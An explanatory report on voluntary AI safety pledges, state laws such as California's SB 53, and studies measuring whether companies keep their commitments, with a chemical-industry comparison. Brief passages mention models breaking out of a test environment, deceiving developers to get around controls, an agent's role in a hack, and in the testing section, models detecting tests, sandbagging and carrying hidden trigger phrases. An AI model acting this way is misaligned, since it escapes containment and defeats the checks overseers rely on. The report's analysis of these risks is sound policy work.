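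On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

Outsiders could check whether the companies kept some of their commitments. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, and to publish a report on each significant new model covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests they had run. Other commitments were too open-ended to break, such as giving priority to research on AI's risks to society.

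The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than all the models already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that released a model only as powerful as GPT-4 did not have to report on it. The text also did not require companies to report their progress to the government, and it did not assign anyone to check that progress.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. A partial replacement came quickly, when President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required AI companies to report the risks of their technology, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He could do so without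 the vote in Congress that repealing a statute requires.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, whereas the companies on the White House lists are mostly American.

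It is also the most precise of the pledges. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company promised not to develop or release the model.

But each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could keep its promise by setting them very high. It could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but no official body was responsible for reading them and reporting which companies had fallen short.

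### The G7 code and its questionnaire

The G7 countries agreed their code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, the same day as Biden's order. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which they had started under Japan's presidency that year. The code lists 11 actions, including internal and independent external testing, reporting on a model's abilities and limits, and protection against theft. Under the code, organisations should take these actions in proportion to the risk, but they decide for themselves what is proportionate.

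No company signed the code. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, followed it up with a voluntary reporting scheme. Organisations fill in a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

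Participating companies all answer the same questions, so readers can compare their answers more easily than their safety frameworks. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and a company with something to hide can decline to take part, so the public probably learns the most about the companies it is least worried about.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles with the participants and published them on 4 December. They include the statements that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense".

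The document's text is more specific than its headings. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that only a human may decide to kill or convict a person, or to refuse them care or freedom. People should also be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). These are real limits, but hospitals, courts and armies make most of these decisions, and they did not make the pledge. A developer could write the limits into its terms of use, but the principles have no mechanism to require this.

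It is unclear whether any company made a promise. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation names only companies whose staff contributed, and Faisal found no list of signatories. If accused of breaking a principle, one of these companies could answer that its staff joined a discussion but never agreed to every sentence.

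The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) that the foundation does not present the principles as regulation, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis praised them for looking "beyond regulation". The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the text but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

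### The White House accord of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Trump administration's own pledge on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls covering what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, staff with the authority to oversee those controls, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

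The accord initially had no dates. In October the administration's AI task force started work and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force and the companies then agreed on deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first review.

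These steps are easy to check, but they show little about safety. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December and give it very little access, and the auditor has no set date to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

| Text | Signatories | Precision | Reporting duty | Follow-up |
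|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Mixed, with some checkable promises and some general aims | Public report on each significant new model | No body to check |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | None | 11 broad actions | Optional OECD questionnaire since 2025 | The OECD publishes answers without auditing them |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | High on what a framework must contain, but companies set the thresholds | Published safety framework | Deadline of February 2025, but no body to check |
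| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Four short commitments, with dates added in December | Internal reports to a board committee | A government task force, but no known penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list of signatories | Ten values with some practical implications | None | None |

Pledges have not become steadily stricter. The Dumfries House accord is vaguer than the Seoul commitments, although it came two and a half years later, when models were far more capable. It has closer government follow-up, but its signatories do not have to show the public anything.

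### From a promised document to a legal one

By December 2025 the testing organisation METR had counted twelve companies with a published safety framework, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Three had published theirs before the Seoul summit: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and Google DeepMind four days beforehand. The other nine published theirs afterwards, some shortly before the Paris deadline, so the pledge probably helped spread a practice that a few leading companies had started.

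In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put these ideas into a narrower bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

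The act's opening findings show its link to the pledges. In them, the legislature notes that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some do not report enough to protect the public. The act made publishing these frameworks compulsory.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Such a company must:

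- publish a framework on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its models and uses outside evaluators, and then follow it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally;
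- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

All developers above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue, must publish basic information about new models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

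The duty to follow the framework is the main change from Seoul. Suppose a company's framework says outsiders will test every new model for hacking ability, and the company then releases one without that test. It would have faced bad press under the Seoul pledge, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the company's annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%, so the fine alone will not deter a large developer.

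The act also gives companies a reason to promise less. It sets no minimum for most of what a framework must contain, so a company that fears a penalty can replace "outsiders will test every model" with "we may involve outsiders where appropriate". It would only have to publish and justify the change.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, by listed means such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls is a separate category, but it counts only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the break-ins of summer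 2026, which caused no reported injuries, may therefore not have been reportable. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face hack cite the act to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by pointing to its agent's autonomy.

EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act's duties for the most capable models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul pledge. But the Code's drafters still had to specify how companies should carry out those duties, and they chose the kind of document that companies had promised in Seoul. Under the Code, companies give the regulator an unredacted framework and sometimes publish a summary, whereas under SB 53 they publish the framework itself, with redactions. A researcher in Brussels may therefore learn more about a company's plans from its Californian filing than from what the EU requires it to publish. SB 53 also applies to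 Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

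| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Supervision | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general enforces |
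| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None of its own |

New York's new office may matter more than the state's shorter deadline. California's emergency service mainly receives reports, and AI is a small part of its work. New York's office will specialise in AI developers and can issue rules, so it could ask for more detail without a new law. It will still need staff who can judge a developer's framework, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to recruit such people.

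### The federal position on state laws

The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI in different ways, but Congress has so far refused to do this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and telling agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with laws they thought too burdensome. The order cannot cancel a state law, which only Congress or a court can do.

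No federal statute exists to replace state rules either. Duball described the September accord as a stopgap, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation and Congress deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The administration may be less firmly opposed to legislation than Duball's account suggests, because Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

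The politics could change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates have published views on what legislation should look like. Gates wants a separate AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures. A federal law could make the state duties national or override them with weaker ones, and companies that dislike several sets of rules have reason to support either.

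### Did pledges prepare the ground for law or delay it?

On a favourable reading, the pledges let governments and companies try out a rule before it became compulsory. In 2023 nobody knew what a good safety framework looked like. By 2025 legislators had a dozen examples, and companies could hardly argue that they were unable to do what they were already doing. SB 53 supports this account well, since its findings refer to the voluntary practice and it mainly requires companies to write the same kind of framework.

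An unfavourable reading is that pledges give politicians something to announce instead of a law, and give companies an argument against one. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 did not include that general exemption. The 2026 accord fits this reading better than any earlier text does, because it comes from an administration that opposes both state rules and a federal statute.

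Pledges might also limit what a law requires. SB 53 requires roughly what the leading companies had already promised and lacks the audits and much of the liability in SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Legislators may have found it easier to make existing promises compulsory than to go further. But the companies and Newsom had objected to SB 1047 for other reasons, including its cost and its focus on the largest models, so SB 53 might have been just as narrow without any pledges.

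South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and had the same pledge, but only South Korea has legislated, so the pledge alone cannot explain the difference. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act seven months after the summit, and the act's safety duties for the most capable systems have applied since January 2026. Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but has not passed any. Prime Minister Andy Burnham now hopes to negotiate a global agreement through the G20, which Britain is about to chair, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

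Records of how particular bills changed or failed would be better evidence of whether pledges delay laws or help them pass than a count of the laws that followed. Governments often turn to pledges when they lack the votes for a law, so a long wait afterwards may be due to the missing votes rather than the pledge. The case that pledges cause delay would be stronger if ministers shelved a finished bill soon after companies signed a pledge and cited the pledge as a reason in their papers. Lobbying letters would also help, especially if a company told legislators that a commitment it praised in public made a similar law unnecessary. The case that pledges help would be stronger if drafters had copied provisions from a pledge, or if companies that had kept a promise stopped opposing a law that required the same thing.

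The new Congress may soon provide such evidence. The six companies that signed the accord have already promised to hire outside auditors. If a member introduces a bill that requires outside audits, the companies could support it because it would also bind their competitors, or oppose it on the grounds that the accord is enough.

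## What measurement shows about whether companies keep their commitments

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 assigned anyone to check whether companies kept them, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who compare the promises with what the companies publish.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by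 discussion.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, or weights, against theft. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because Palantir scores zero in the abstract's average but has full marks in the detailed results. Both figures are low, but some of the companies hardly develop models, and describing defences in detail may help attackers.

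Some of the high scores are too generous. The average for watermarking and similar labels on AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to the US government's AI Safety Institute Consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The pledge doesn't define what protecting children requires, so the researchers accepted any constructive step.

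The 53% is best read as the share of the pledge for which a diligent outsider could find some evidence.

### The promised safety frameworks

The Seoul pledge's promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published one. At least 30% of the signatories broke the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

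Stelling and colleagues then scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The researchers also combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion. The result was 54%, so a typical company could triple its score just by copying what its competitors already promise. The largest gap was in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although other industries have used internal auditors for decades. But there was little to copy on some subjects. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none described a way to look for kinds of risk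 nobody has thought of yet.

A score of 18% measures how much a company promises in its framework, not how many of those promises it keeps. The criteria describe an ideal that young companies could hardly have reached. Three of the researchers had also helped write the proposal that the criteria come from, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write the framework that came third. They disclose the work for G42 and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

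### How commitments change after publication

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks. Seven companies had issued at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.

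Zhu then read the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted the material changes into three groups. A change is *announced* if a reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account names the commitment or its type without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is *silent* if the account doesn't identify it at all.

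The silent revision rate (SRR) is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. For a given revision, let $m$ be the number of material changes, $q$ the number of those that are partially announced and $s$ the number that are silent:

$$\text{strict SRR} = \frac{s + q}{m} \qquad \text{lenient SRR} = \frac{s}{m}$$

The strict rate treats a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient rate does not.

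Zhu works through Anthropic's update of its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes. Anthropic published a changelog, an entry in its version history and a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit. Without the redline, a reader would learn of three changes. The changelog mentions a fourth, on how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not its direction. Neither text mentions the fifth, which affects when a model used inside the company needs a risk report. So $m = 5$, $q = 1$ and $s = 1$:

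$$\text{strict SRR} = \frac{1 + 1}{5} = 40\% \qquad \text{lenient SRR} = \frac{1}{5} = 20\%$$

Two changes are silent under the strict reading, and one is silent under the lenient reading. With the redline, both rates fall to zero because it shows every edit, but it doesn't identify which edits matter.

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30%) under the lenient reading. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

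Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. Some companies disclosed such changes. Meta recorded in its changelog that its rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", and later replaced this with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. It did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

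The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48%. Neither figure accounts for how important each commitment is. A new promise to hold an annual review would not make up for dropping a promise to pause development.

Under the strict reading, companies made 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings silently. Under the lenient reading, the rates were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

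The study's main limitation is that Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round and most of the checking, and Anthropic's own frameworks were among the texts. Two further Claude models agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on which ones the companies had announced. Agreement on the second question was about 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is therefore safer to cite, though it drops to 49% when whole sections are counted instead of single commitments.

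California's SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since January 2026. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. There is no sign yet that the law has made companies' accounts more complete, though eight revisions are too few to show that it failed.

### Transparency and the Code

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose about their main models, whether or not they have promised to. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the number of users. The average score was about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

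The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but that drop overstates the decline in transparency. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also points out, and had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

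Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found a similar pattern when it compared the documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories did better almost entirely on use and deployment, and were no more open about training data or computing costs.

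*MÖVE* is the closest so far to a study of the Code's effect, but it cannot show whether the Code had any. The signatories it covers are Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which sell access to their models and would need usage policies even without the Code. The Code would also have little effect on public documentation of training data, because the technical details go to the AI Office and non-signatories must publish the summary too.

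Outsiders can hardly measure compliance with the Code's safety chapter, because the full frameworks and Model Reports go only to the AI Office. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Mistral has signed the whole Code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that outsiders have not seen.

### The first allegations under SB 53

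SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, so outsiders can at least look for breaches. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of at least three breaches in the law's first year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI published a framework for the law in May. It promised to check each new model for the same four risks that the EU Code requires companies to assess, including loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The published documentation for these models gives no tiers.

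OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy does not assess loss of control, and OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment that July.

It is easy to verify that the tiers are missing, but no court or regulator has decided whether their absence is a breach. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, which would have followed its framework but might still have violated the law's separate requirement to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

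The case also shows how much enforcement depends on volunteers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A watchdog can notice that a table is missing from a public document, but not that a company filled it in without running the tests.

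### Public evidence and actual conduct

All these scores depend on what companies choose to publish. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that kept the other seven without publishing evidence could still score zero on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies should show publicly how they keep their public promises.

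A company's documents can also make its conduct look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Salesforce counted its rewards for people who report security flaws towards its White House commitments, but did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The two errors do not cancel out, because scores based on documents favour companies with the staff to write them. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine in its 2026 index answered. Surveys can reveal unpublished practices, but they still rely on companies' own accounts of what they do.

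### How the choice of criteria affects the scores

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of these assessments. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to unilaterally pause development if a model gets too dangerous.

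| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Content of safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety practices, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
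| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in every column, which makes their lead fairly credible. Scores in different columns are not comparable, because the standards differ. Anthropic scores 80% when any constructive step earns a point and 34% when the benchmark is a nuclear plant. The middle of the ranking is less stable. Meta narrowly beats Google on the content of its framework, because Google's text uses more discretionary wording, but is well behind Google on overall practices. IBM came first for transparency with 95 out of 100 but scored only 53% on the White House commitments.

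Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, but its score dropped only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing a grade boundary at 2.3.

Some of the institute's indicators also reflect its own views. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably decline to sign that statement and still test its models well. The experts decide how to weight each indicator and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much these indicators affect the overall grades.

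### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows what companies would have done if they had promised nothing. OpenAI published a long document on GPT-4's risks and limits in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would report on its models. Similar reports in 2024 would count as keeping that promise, but OpenAI might well have written them anyway.

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Two extra months of work are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers suspect the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better, which is plausible because the White House had started with the leading developers.

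One way to estimate the effect of a commitment is to compare the change among signatories with the change among similar companies that did not sign. Suppose signatories of a code rise from 50 to 60 points on some measure of safety practice, while non-signatories rise from 30 to 38. Signatories improved by 10 points and non-signatories by 8, so the best estimate of the code's effect is 2 points, much less than the 22-point gap between their final scores.

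Researchers do not yet have the data to tell whether signing commitments changes what companies do. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after they had signed. The transparency index has scores from several years, but its indicators changed just as the Code took effect. Only a few dozen companies are involved, and they chose whether to sign. Companies that refused the Code are also an imperfect comparison group, because the AI Office measures their practices against it and SB 53 covers the largest of them.

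With fairly little work, researchers could apply the White House indicators to documents from before July 2023, which would at least show how much changed after the pledge. Internal records would be better evidence, especially if they showed that managers had planned to skip a test but ran it because of the commitment. For now, the best sign of an effect is probably the timing of the safety frameworks, since nine of the twelve companies published theirs only after promising to do so in Seoul.

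It is also unclear whether a silent revision rate of 64% is unusually high, because nobody has calculated the rate for other industries' safety documents.

### Outside audits

An auditor with access to internal records could settle many of the questions that public documents leave open. For the framework that promises outside tests of every new model's hacking ability, the auditor would start from the version in force on the release date, since the current one might be weaker. The auditor would then read the testers' contract and results, check whether the testers had a version of the model without safeguards, and ask them privately whether the company had restricted their work. The audit report could state for each commitment whether the company kept it, broke it or left too little evidence to tell.

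Stelling and colleagues argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with good documents. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that California must strengthen its system for assessing AI companies. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. California has also adopted laws on independent audits and assessments of AI, which the governor's office describes as setting the country's first such standards (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

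The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one and limit what the auditor sees. A regulator could solve much of this problem by approving the auditors, letting them choose which records to inspect, and requiring companies to publish the main findings. But qualified people are scarce, and the AI Office, the state governments and the companies all want to hire them.

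Wang and colleagues propose some improvements that do not need auditors. Governments would write more precise commitments, fit them to each company's business, and require a public progress report, for example after six months. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a framework and the direction of each change. The EU Code requires a changelog and SB 53 requires a justification, but a company can satisfy both with a general description of what it changed. The AI Office receives every update to a signatory's framework, so it could calculate the silent revision rate without any new law.

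### What testing cannot verify

An audit can show that a company ran the tests it promised, but passing those tests may not prove that the model is safe. *Position* (2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governance now relies on.

Behavioural tests are much better at proving that a danger exists than at proving that it doesn't. If a model breaks into a simulated company network even once, testers know it can. But suppose they run a model through 10,000 realistic tasks and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about three times in 10,000 tasks. If customers gave it 100 million such tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 30,000 times daily.

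That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. A model that detects a test might behave well only during the test, or it might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind would not reveal either behaviour. They also would not reliably expose a hidden instruction that takes effect only after a particular phrase, because testers would have to guess the phrase.

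One response is to give auditors more access to the model. *Position* cites a 2024 paper in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than "black-box" access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With the parameters and training records, an auditor could search for signs of a hidden goal or check what the developer had trained the model to do. But methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are still immature, so finding no problems with them would not prove much yet. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel also objected that "detection is not prevention".

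The argument is strongest against claims about what a model would never do, and weaker against claims about the precautions around it. An auditor can check whether a test machine has an internet connection, who can copy the parameters and whether staff can shut the model down mid-task. Companies could therefore make more of their commitments checkable by promising specific precautions and explaining why these would hold even if the model behaved worse than it had in the tests.

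## What older voluntary and co-regulatory schemes show

Some of the comparisons still missing for AI exist for older industries. Researchers have compared thousands of chemical plants inside and outside a voluntary programme over many years.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, a year after a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The main US chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. Nash finds that trade associations impose codes like this only in industries that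 the public or the government distrusts.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no results that a company had to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste and emissions but chose by how much, and a scheme to save office paper could count. Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

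King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which US manufacturers must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business:

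$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit} \qquad RE_{it} = E_{it} - E^*_{it}$$

Here $e_{cit}$ is the amount of chemical $c$ that plant $i$ emitted in year $t$, and $w_c$ is the chemical's weight. A pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. $E^*_{it}$ is the emission a regression predicts for a plant like it, so a positive $RE_{it}$ means the plant is dirtier than its peers. The study standardises $RE_{it}$.

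Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no benefit from membership using either of two methods. In the first, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members after 1990, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where one standard deviation of the annual change is about 0.4. This small difference was not statistically significant in the second, which controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. But the second method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

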